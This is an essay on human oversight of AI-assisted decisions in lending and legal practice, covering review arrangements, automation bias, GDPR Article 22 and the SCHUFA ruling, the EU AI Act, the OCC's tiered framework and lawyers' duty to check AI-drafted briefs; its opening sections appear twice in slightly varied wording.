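# Human Responsibility for AI-Assisted Decisions in Law and Finance: Review, Records and Accountability

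## What human review of an AI recommendation means

In human review of an AI recommendation, a person examines software output, such as a credit score, a recommendation or a draft document, and decides what to do with it. Lenders, financial advisers, lawyers and judges increasingly work this way. Software used in this way is called decision support. The final determination is the act that takes legal or practical effect, such as refusing a loan, filing a brief or entering a judgment. Law and professional rules hold a person or a firm responsible for it.

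The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that at least one person must actively monitor an automated system, evaluate its decisions and be able to step in. The EDPS considers this oversight meaningful only if it improves the decisions, and thinks much existing oversight is superficial.

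### A score and a draft

In one hypothetical case, a loan officer opens an application. A scoring model has given the applicant 590, and the bank's cut-off is 620, so the system recommends refusal. In another, a lawyer has used a language model (software that generates text in reply to a written request) to draft a brief (a written argument to a court). The lawyer must sign the brief before filing it.

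The applicant's credit score of 590 is a prediction based on how borrowers with similar records have behaved. The loan officer can check the information that went into it, for instance whether an unpaid phone bill on the credit file belongs to someone else with the same name. But she has to decide without knowing whether the applicant will repay, and if she refuses the loan, she will never find out whether the prediction was right.

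It is hard to say when a score-based recommendation is wrong. Suppose that one of every six applicants with a score of 590 defaults, and that the bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default. Lending to all six would lose $1,000 overall, so refusing them makes commercial sense. But if "wrong" means "this person would have repaid", five of the six refusals are wrong, and nobody can tell which. For a reviewer with a single file, a more workable test is whether the recommendation holds up against the facts she could have obtained that day.

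A draft brief makes dozens of separate claims, many of which a lawyer can check immediately. He can look up whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation matches the court's judgment. These checks can reveal a fabricated citation, which is a reference produced by a language model to a case or quotation that does not exist. A fabricated citation reads just like a real one, so he has to look up every citation. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument built on it takes more judgment.

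Recommending and deciding are also separate steps, though software can combine them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the loan case, the prediction is a score of 590. The recommendation is to refuse, because 590 is below the cut-off of 620, which people at the bank chose. The officer then decides, and execution is sending the letter. An officer who disagrees might be disputing the score or the cut-off, which are different complaints. The brief involves no prediction of this kind, only a draft, a decision to file it, and the filing.

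### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each output before it takes effect, and on the loop when outputs take effect unless a monitoring person intervenes. The difference is clear when the reviewer is off sick. If a loan officer is in the loop, the application waits for approval, but if she is on the loop, the refusal letter goes out without her.

People use "in the loop" more loosely than this. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law already governs these arrangements, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as in the loop, and they warn that even this definition is misleading. Part of the confusion comes from the phrase's history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential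 actions, and to machine learning, where human responses become training data. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), regulation that exempted systems with a human role also gave organisations a reason to claim such a role without explaining what the human did.

Reviewers can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, as when the officer refuses the loan although the phone bill isn't the applicant's, or the lawyer leaves a fabricated citation in. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct one, as when the lawyer strikes out a real and useful case because he distrusts anything the model found. An override is any decision to depart from the system's recommendation, rightly or wrongly. A remedy for one error may make the other more common, since a reviewer who learns to distrust the software will probably reject some good recommendations too.

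Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it, is a possible cause of over-reliance. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated when the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Its example, which I would treat with caution, is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decisions but frequently followed the rating.

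## What human review of an AI recommendation means

Human review of an AI recommendation means that a person examines software output, such as a credit score or a draft document, and decides what to do with it. Lenders, financial advisers, lawyers and judges increasingly work this way. Software used like this is called decision support. The final determination is the act that takes legal or practical effect, such as refusing a loan, filing a brief or entering a judgment. Law and professional rules hold a person or a firm responsible for that act.

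The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a demanding standard for review in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). At least one person must actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to step in. The EDPS considers this oversight meaningful only if it improves the decisions, and it thinks much existing oversight is superficial.

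### A score and a draft

In one hypothetical case, a loan officer opens an application. A scoring model has given the applicant 590, below the bank's cut-off of 620, so the system recommends refusal. In another, a lawyer has drafted a brief, a written argument to a court, using a language model, which is software that generates text in reply to a written request. The lawyer must sign the brief before filing it.

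The 590 is a prediction based on how borrowers with similar records have behaved. The officer can check the information that went into the score, for instance whether an unpaid phone bill on the credit file belongs to someone else with the same name. But she can't know at the time of the decision whether this applicant will repay, and if she refuses the loan, she will never learn whether the prediction was right.

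This makes it hard to say when a score-based recommendation is wrong. Suppose one in every six applicants with a score of 590 defaults, and the bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan but loses $6,000 on each default. Lending to all six would lose $1,000 overall, so refusing them makes commercial sense, even though five would have repaid. If "wrong" means "this person would have repaid", most of those refusals are wrong and nobody can tell which. For a reviewer with a single file, a more workable meaning is that the facts she could have had that day don't support the recommendation.

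A draft brief makes dozens of separate claims, and a lawyer can check many of them during the review. The lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation matches the court's judgment. This exposes fabricated citations, which are references produced by a language model to cases or quotations that do not exist. A fabricated citation can read just like a real one, so the lawyer has to look up every citation. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument built on it takes more judgment.

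Recommending and deciding are separate steps, though software can combine them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the loan case, the prediction is a score of 590. The recommendation is to refuse, because 590 is below the cut-off of 620 that people at the bank chose. The officer then decides, and execution is sending the letter. An officer who disagrees might be disputing the score or the cut-off, which are different complaints. The brief involves no such prediction, only a draft, a decision to file it, and the filing.

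### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each output before it takes effect, and on the loop when outputs take effect unless a person monitoring them intervenes. For example, if a loan officer is off sick, an application waits if she is in the loop, but a refusal letter goes out without her review if she is on the loop.

People use the phrase "human in the loop" more loosely than this. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law already governs these arrangements, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as in the loop, but warn that even their own definition is problematic. The confusion is partly historical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to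 machine learning, where human responses become training data. Regulation also encouraged vagueness, according to *Humanwashing* (2026), because exempting systems with a human role gave organisations a reason to claim such a role without explaining what the human did.

Reviewers can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, as when the officer refuses the loan although the phone bill isn't the applicant's, or the lawyer leaves in a fabricated citation. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation, as when the lawyer strikes out a real and useful case because he distrusts anything the model found. An override is any decision that departs from the system's recommendation, rightly or wrongly. Reducing one kind of error may increase the other, since a reviewer who learns to distrust the software will probably reject some good recommendations too.

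Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it, is one possible cause of over-reliance. The EDPS argues that when a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the rating. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of automation bias, however, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Agreement in cases where the evidence in the file contradicted the rating would show automation bias.

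### Three arrangements

The phrase "in the loop" does not specify how much the person can change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to define this in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* using a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the "oracle") a question, and continue with the answer. In their analysis, the human reviewer is the oracle.

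Everything then turns on what they call a real query. A question to the human is real if the computation can branch at that point and the branches can end in at least two different outputs. The human may also stop the machine, which then produces no output at all, but stopping doesn't count as one of the different outputs. Counting real queries gives three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Real queries | Mathematical counterpart | What the loan officer does |
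|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function: the input alone fixes the output | Releases the refusal letter or blocks it, and cannot turn it into an approval |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, and the answer is the output | Many-one reduction | Reads the file and the 590, then approves, refuses or offers a smaller loan |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit set in advance | Turing reduction | Answers questions as the assessment proceeds, and each answer changes what the system computes next |

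Chiodo and colleagues suggest questions for the last row, such as whether the applicant's postcode is relevant or what information could stand in for a missing credit history. Questions like these give an officer a chance to notice that the system is using information it shouldn't.

The same screen can belong to different rows of the table, depending on what its buttons do. An officer who can press "confirm" or "reject" is a trivial monitor if "reject" only holds back the letter, but she is taking an endpoint action if "reject" grants the loan. A longer form doesn't necessarily move her down the table either, because a fixed list of questions is computationally close to one big question at the end, according to the analysis. The two are very different for a person, since twenty yes-or-no questions make a manageable form, while the equivalent single question has 2<sup>20</sup> possible answers,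 just over a million.

The definitions describe what a design permits, but in real lending the trouble often lies in what people do with it. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. On their reading, the lender appeared to have an endpoint action, but its staff looked only at the agency's score, which a machine could have done as easily, so the arrangement amounted to trivial monitoring. Yet the staff presumably could have answered differently, so by the formal definition the query was still real. Chiodo and colleagues concede that a real query can be pointless, such as asking a human "What is 1+1?", and that auditing a working arrangement is much harder than defining one. It seems best to use the table to ask what power the officer has, and to treat whether she uses it as a separate question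 that needs evidence. For consumer credit, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) note in *Crediting Humans* that there is little empirical understanding of the human's role in practice.

An endpoint action can also fail because the reviewer receives too little information to act on. Chiodo and colleagues analyse the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, where the alarm system (which involved no AI) sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without an exact location. A guard searched the wrong attic, and more than thirty minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. The loan officer is in a similar position if she receives only the number 590 with no reasons, because she has the power to decide but too little information to base a decision on.

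Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the human more chances to spot a problem and bring in outside knowledge. They argue this from the structure of the arrangements and don't test it on reviewers. They also note that once human and machine have shaped each other's contributions over many rounds, even a full log may not show whose input produced a mistake, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

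If the lawyer asks for a brief, receives one and edits it, he is close to an endpoint action. If he asks for a draft, corrects a fact and then asks for a stronger second section, he is in an involved interaction, and working back and forth with a language model is one of the examples given for that category. But ten rounds spent on tone and structure can leave a fabricated citation in place, and by then he may be less alert to it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill at the same time. The lawyer fills both, because he is checking a text that he helped to write.

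### Four purposes of review

Whether any of these arrangements is good enough depends on what the review is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons policymakers might want a human in the loop, including slowing a system down and preserving jobs, and observe that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. Four purposes matter most for the loan and the brief, and some of them combine reasons from that list.

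Human review can catch errors, as when an officer notices that a phone bill belongs to someone else or a lawyer finds that a cited case does not exist. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment-benefit fraud. It accused people and began to take their wages and tax refunds with no human involved, and a later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent were wrong, which is still a very poor rate. Review may not account for the whole difference, because the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest.

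**Exercising discretion in unusual cases.** The software may work as designed and still make a recommendation that doesn't suit the case. The missed payments really are the applicant's, but they all fall in the three months she spent in hospital. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example in which a system estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Similarly, the lawyer's draft may make a sound argument that would damage this particular client. But an officer who treats every applicant as an exception loses the main benefit of a common rule, which is consistent treatment of similar cases. Discretion can also serve as an excuse. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined policy documents on controversial risk-assessment tools in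 the United States and found that they present human discretion as a safety valve. One agency claimed that its tool had few if any unintended adverse effects because workers were willing to use their discretion.

**Human review gives the affected person someone to appeal to.** The applicant wants to explain about the hospital to somebody who can listen, give reasons and change the result. On a strong version of this view, a human's presence in itself shows respect for the person. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version easier to accept, in which the human matters for what they do, such as hearing context or making it possible to contest the outcome. They cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, and infer that a human might make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons given are accurate. The lawyer's client likewise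 needs someone to question about the brief, and a lawyer who hasn't read the cases can't answer.

**Fixing legal responsibility.** Somebody must answer for the final determination, and a named reviewer supplies that somebody.

Different purposes of review require different reviewers. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, argue in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that an organisation should decide the purpose before it picks the reviewer. A reviewer checking accuracy needs to know the subject, while one checking legal compliance needs to know the rules. For an appeal, the loan applicant needs an officer with authority to change the outcome. Assigning responsibility requires the least of the reviewer, because almost anyone can be named as responsible.

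A signature can establish who is accountable for a decision even if the signer failed to catch its errors. Suppose a lawyer skims an AI draft for tone, finds it persuasive and signs it, but one of its fourteen citations is fabricated. The court knows whom to hold to account, but the false case is still in the file. Similarly, if a loan officer clicks "confirm" four seconds after opening an application, the bank's records show a name and a time, even though the applicant was refused because of a stranger's phone bill. The same failure occurred on a large scale in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS recounts that investigations found many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

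*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that responsibility encourages checking, because a person who will bear the consequences of mistakes has an incentive to minimise them. This is plausible for the lawyer, who can look up fourteen cases in an afternoon. The incentive does much less for a loan officer who sees only a score of 590 and a cut-off of 620, because she lacks the information she needs to check the recommendation. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human may legitimately carry the responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the reviewer becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who is blamed for an outcome they could not affect. Elish's related term, "moral crumple zone", highlights that blaming the officer protects the people who bought the model and set the cut-off.

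## Deciding which decisions a person must approve

A bank that uses AI in fifty places can't have a person study every output. It has to sort its uses so that some outputs wait for a person's approval, some take effect while a person watches, and the rest get an occasional check. It starts with the law, because some legal rules depend on whether a person made the decision, and a bank can't ignore those rules to save money. Where the law leaves the choice open, it depends mostly on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it.

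Four uses of AI make good test cases. Two are the refusal of the loan applicant who scored 590 and the lawyer's brief, both discussed earlier. The other two are at the bank that refused the loan, where a language model summarises the applicant's credit file for the loan officer and a fraud-detection system freezes a customer's account after a suspicious payment.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

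Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble includes the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing the 590 applicant is therefore serious enough to qualify, and Article 22 covers the refusal if software alone made the decision.

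Article 22 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Article 22 therefore doesn't require a lender to have an officer approve every refusal. The lender can have an officer decide beforehand, which takes the case outside the article, or it can use an exception and provide an officer afterwards for applicants who ask.

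A decision can count as automated even when a person reviews it. In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities called for review that is more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A loan officer who reads the file carefully but has no authority to grant the loan doesn't meet that standard.

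In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered an earlier step, the score itself. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what had gone into the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, and the applicant went to court. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

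The court disagreed and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in legal protection, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The law firm TLT points out that SCHUFA would then not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank would have to but didn't have the information.

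The court set no percentage for "strongly". It relied on a finding that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". If 1,000 people a month score below 620 at the hypothetical bank and its officers lend to eight of them, the refusal rate is 99.2 percent, which looks like "almost all cases". But the rate alone doesn't show whether officers copy the score or study each file and seldom find anything to contradict it. A lender in this position would want to show what else its officers examined, and how often they corrected an entry and had the applicant rescored. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that evidence, because the judgment gives no method for measuring reliance.

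Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* sets out two further consequences of the judgment. The court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an applicant doesn't have to invoke it. It also extended the article to companies that produce scores for others to use. An exception may still permit the scoring, but TLT notes that the judgment left unclear whether one applied to SCHUFA. National law can't create an unlimited exception. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, it must not predetermine how the competing interests are balanced.

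The argument about a gap in protection applies only when two organisations are involved. If the bank builds its own scoring model, it both holds the information about the score and makes the decision, so there is no gap. This leaves the simpler question of whether an officer really made the decision. If the score of 590 came from an outside agency, the agency may be making an automated decision of its own.

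In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a lender could rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the same decision. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026, and a lender should check whether it has become law before relying on either wording.

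### The United Kingdom's test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles. Under these, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision is based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

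For the loan officer, this factor depends on what she adds to the decision. If she reads the score of 590, compares it with 620 and presses "confirm", the decision rests entirely on profiling. If she calls the phone company about the unpaid bill and learns that it belongs to someone else, her involvement is clearly meaningful. Most real cases will fall between these two, such as when an officer spends two minutes reading the whole file and agrees with the score.

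The EU and the UK differ more in the consequences of failing the test than in its wording. In the EU, a lender needs an exception before it can let software refuse anybody. In the UK, software may take most kinds of significant decision alone if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British lender could therefore let software refuse the 590 applicant and have the officer deal only with applicants who object.

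Both systems are stricter about health data and other especially sensitive information. The applicant who missed three payments while in hospital is better off if the bank knows why. But if the bank's software uses her hospital stay to make the decision without a person, even in her favor, the bank needs a stronger legal basis than it would if the software used only her payment history.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

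Whether Article 22 applies depends on how an organisation took a particular decision, while duties under the EU's AI Act depend mainly on what a system is for. If the system's intended purpose is on a list of high-risk uses, the Act imposes duties on both the provider (the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

In credit, the list covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. In insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals, but only for life and health policies, so a system that prices car insurance isn't on it. In the courts, it covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It doesn't cover systems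 used by a party's lawyer, so whether a legal research tool is high-risk can depend on who uses it.

A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act gives four situations where this exemption may apply, one of which is when the system performs a preparatory task for an assessment on the list. The preamble's examples of such tasks include indexing, searching or linking files, and translating documents. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system.

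The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. That rules out credit scoring, even though a score would ordinarily be said to prepare for the officer's decision. The legislature, like the court in SCHUFA, did not let a scorer avoid its duties because a person acts on the score later. However, a scoring rule written entirely by people, with fixed points for each answer, may fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only executes such rules.

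Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

None of this requires a person to approve each output. A human on the loop, with a good display and a working stop control, could satisfy Article 14. The article requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two people must normally verify the match.

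Under Article 26, a bank that deploys an AI system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if the bank discovers certain serious risks. A bank meets the monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules of financial services law. Article 26 also sets duties on keeping logs and informing the people affected.

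The two articles divide responsibility between the provider and the bank, but neither specifies how much time an officer needs for each application. The provider designs the override button but doesn't know how many files she will receive each day. The bank does know and has to give her "support", but it could buy a well-designed system, train its staff and still give each of them forty seconds per application. I would interpret "necessary support" as including enough time.

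These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply to the listed uses, including those in credit, insurance and courts, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, so lenders can't use the postponement as a reason to drop human review.

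### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

US bank supervisors have taken a looser approach. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), on 4 November 2026. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence.

The framework creates no new requirements. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, and that departing from it does not in itself establish a violation. A departure alone also doesn't justify a "matter requiring attention", an examiner's formal criticism of a bank. Since 2 November 2026, examiners have been able to issue one only for an actual breach of banking law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. Mayer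 Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

In a footnote, the OCC explains that the framework applies more to generative AI, which produces text or other content, and to agentic AI, which can take actions. For other models, including an ordinary credit score, the OCC refers examiners to the banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk management.

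Controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. The OCC suggests classifying a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and how much human oversight there is, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based program that can move money may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

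Crowell & Moring reproduce the four tiers that the OCC offers as illustrations:

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly autonomously; hard to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Real-time credit decisions, releasing a fraud hold, autonomous payments |
| 2, high | Acts directly or gives heavily weighted decision support; human on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, handling money-laundering alerts |
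| 3, moderate | Decision support with a mandatory human in the loop; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summarising internal documents for credit memos, assisted research |
| 4, low | No direct action, no exposure to customer or financial data, fully under human control | Internal productivity tools, general questions from employees |

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for assigning tiers: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance (where the system comes from). Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes explainability in lending as whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale that meets its legal obligations, such as the duty to give a refused applicant reasons. Two banks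 could reasonably put the same tool in different tiers because, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, there is no compulsory formula for combining the factors and no fixed set of controls for each tier.

The framework defines a human in the loop in the usual way, but its definition of a human on the loop is stricter than the label often implies. The person must be actively monitoring and have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene, so an officer who is on the rota but absent doesn't qualify.

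For either role, the reviewer needs expertise, information, authority and capacity, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. Without them, review becomes what the OCC calls "a nominal click". The same can happen when there are too many approvals or when a monitoring arrangement leaves too little time to intervene. These points address the actual difficulty more closely than Article 26 does, but examiners can only ask about them, not enforce them as rules.

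Before deploying a system, a bank may write a purpose statement that separates what the system can do alone from what a person must review or approve. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state these limits in terms they can test. "Assists with lending decisions" is too vague to test, but if the statement says "may summarise a credit file, may not recommend approval or refusal", somebody can look through a hundred summaries and count the recommendations. The OCC adds that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the output looks reasonable.

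One of the framework's sixteen components covers documentation and auditability. An article in the National Law Review describes the aim as keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. According to Crowell & Moring, a bank that puts a use in a lower tier because a person reviews it may need to show that the review worked. Records of approvals and interventions can help with that, while logs of the system's activity show whether the system stayed within its authority.

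### An order for the questions

Human involvement has a different effect under each of these tests. Under the EU's GDPR, a real human decision takes a case out of Article 22. A credit-scoring system stays on the AI Act's high-risk list even if a person makes the decision. In the OCC's tiers, a mandatory human approver can help move a use from Tier 2 to Tier 3, where controls may be lighter.

That last effect is awkward. A bank could add an approver, lower the rating because of her, and then give her less time because the rating is low. Her presence would justify the conditions that make her useless. The OCC's warning about nominal clicks partly guards against this, but the simplest protection is to rate each use first as though nobody reviewed it. A bank could put the questions in this order:

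1. **What happens if nobody does anything?** If the letter goes out or the account stays frozen, the software is acting, whatever the bank calls the arrangement.
2. **Does the result seriously affect an identifiable person?** If so, Article 22 or its British replacement applies unless somebody with the power to change the result really decides.
3. **Is the system's intended purpose on the AI Act's list?** If it is, the bank must assign a competent overseer once the duties apply, even if the law allows outputs to take effect without approval.
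4. **How bad would a mistake be without a reviewer, and could anyone reverse it?** The OCC's factors are useful here, including for organisations that the OCC doesn't supervise.
5. **Which arrangement fits?** Serious mistakes that are hard to undo call for approval beforehand. If delay would itself do the damage, a person on the loop may be better. The bank should lower the rating only when it has evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

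The fourth step requires care in deciding whose loss counts. A refused loan is easy for the bank to reverse, because the applicant can apply again next month, but by then she may have lost the house she wanted to buy.

### Sorting the four uses

| Use | Article 22 and the UK test | EU AI Act | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the 590 applicant | Covered if the officer adds little to the score | High-risk | Mostly outside for an ordinary score; Tier 1 or 2 for generative or agentic systems |
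| The brief | Not covered | Not high-risk for a party's lawyer | Outside, unless a bank uses the tool |
| Summary of the credit file | Normally not covered | Possibly exempt as preparatory, unless it profiles | Tier 3 |
| Fraud alert that freezes an account | Probably covered | Not high-risk | Not an example; probably Tier 1 or 2 |

A lender that wants to keep the 590 loan refusal outside Article 22 needs to involve an officer who has the file and can grant the loan. The AI Act's duties still apply. In the United States, the tool's classification depends on the technology, though the applicant receives the same letter in every case. An ordinary scoring model falls under the April 2026 guidance. If the bank replaced it with a language model that assesses the file, the new tool would look like AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. If that tool refused applicants itself in real time, it would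 belong in Tier 1.

The OCC's categories don't fit the officer's position perfectly either. Tier 2 seems the better place for a recommendation based on a cut-off, even when she approves every refusal and her job sounds like Tier 3, which covers decision support that a person must approve. The recommendation carries great weight, and a credit file is full of sensitive data.

None of these tests requires the lawyer to check his brief. Drafting an argument isn't an automated decision about a person, and the AI Act's court category covers judges rather than advocates. The OCC has no authority over a law firm. If a bank's own lawyers used the tool, it might resemble the internal drafting assistance that the OCC treats as less risky, but only until someone filed the draft with a court. The OCC used AI similarly on its own framework and, according to a footnote, a human "reviewed, edited, and approved"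 the content.

A fabricated citation in a filed brief can damage the client's case and mislead the court, and the judge may read the brief before anyone corrects it. Those consequences alone are enough reason for a person to approve every brief before filing. The lawyer's duty to do so comes from professional rules and the rules of court, which apply to any document he signs, however he produced it. An organisation that classified its AI uses only by AI-specific law would wrongly treat drafting briefs as a use that needs no approval.

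**The credit-file summary** is the use that changes category most easily. The OCC's examples place document summaries for credit memos in Tier 3, where an officer reviews the output and can go back to the originals. A summary that only shortens the file is also a good candidate for the AI Act's preparatory exemption, if the system counts as a creditworthiness tool at all. But if the model adds the line "history suggests poor payment discipline", it has evaluated the applicant's reliability from her personal data. That is profiling, so the exemption no longer applies.

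A summary can also decide a case by omission. The applicant's file contains three missed payments and a letter about her hospital stay. If the summary includes the payments but not the letter, an officer who reads nothing else will probably refuse the loan, and neither the officer nor the applicant will know that the letter was left out. SCHUFA concerned a probability value, so it is unclear whether its reasoning applies to a written summary, but the argument for extending it is strong if officers refuse nearly everyone whose summary is unfavourable. The OCC, quoted by Mayer Brown, similarly warns that a tool approved for internal research may need another review before it becomes "decision-relevant". A bank could allow summaries without approving each one first, provided that officers open the original file before refusing a loan.

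The tests disagree most about the **fraud alert**. Under the AI Act, a fraud-detection system isn't high-risk, because the credit category excludes it and no other category obviously fits a private bank. But if a customer can't pay her rent because her account is frozen, that probably counts as a significant effect under Article 22. The bank would then need an exception, perhaps a national law on fraud prevention, which the GDPR's preamble mentions as a possible basis. In the UK, the bank could freeze the account automatically if it provided the safeguards.

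The OCC's examples put releasing a fraud hold in Tier 1 but don't mention placing one. That makes sense for the bank, because money released by mistake may be unrecoverable, while a mistaken hold can be lifted with one click. But placing a hold is also a direct action with a high impact on the customer, and it does more harm the longer the hold lasts. Based on the profile alone, I would put it in at least Tier 2, and in Tier 1 if the system can keep an account frozen without anyone looking at it.

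Requiring an analyst to approve each freeze would be a poor remedy, because a thief could empty the account while the alert waited in her queue. It is safer to let the software freeze the account at once and have a person check the freeze within a short deadline. When the evidence of fraud is strong, a person should also have to approve releasing the hold. The deadline has to apply on weekends too. If the system freezes an account at six on Friday evening and the analyst returns on Monday, a customer whose rent is due on Saturday gets no human review in time to pay it.

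## Who answers for AI-assisted work in law

The lawyer who signs a brief answers for all of it, even if a language model wrote every word. In US federal courts this responsibility comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who presents a brief certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable argument for changing it. Rules of professional conduct add duties that also cover work that is not filed in court.

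### What a signature certifies

The lawyer certifies what he believes after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who reads a case carefully but misjudges it may still have complied, but one who never opened the case has made no inquiry. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on. The lawyer filing the hypothetical brief must therefore read all fourteen cases it cites.

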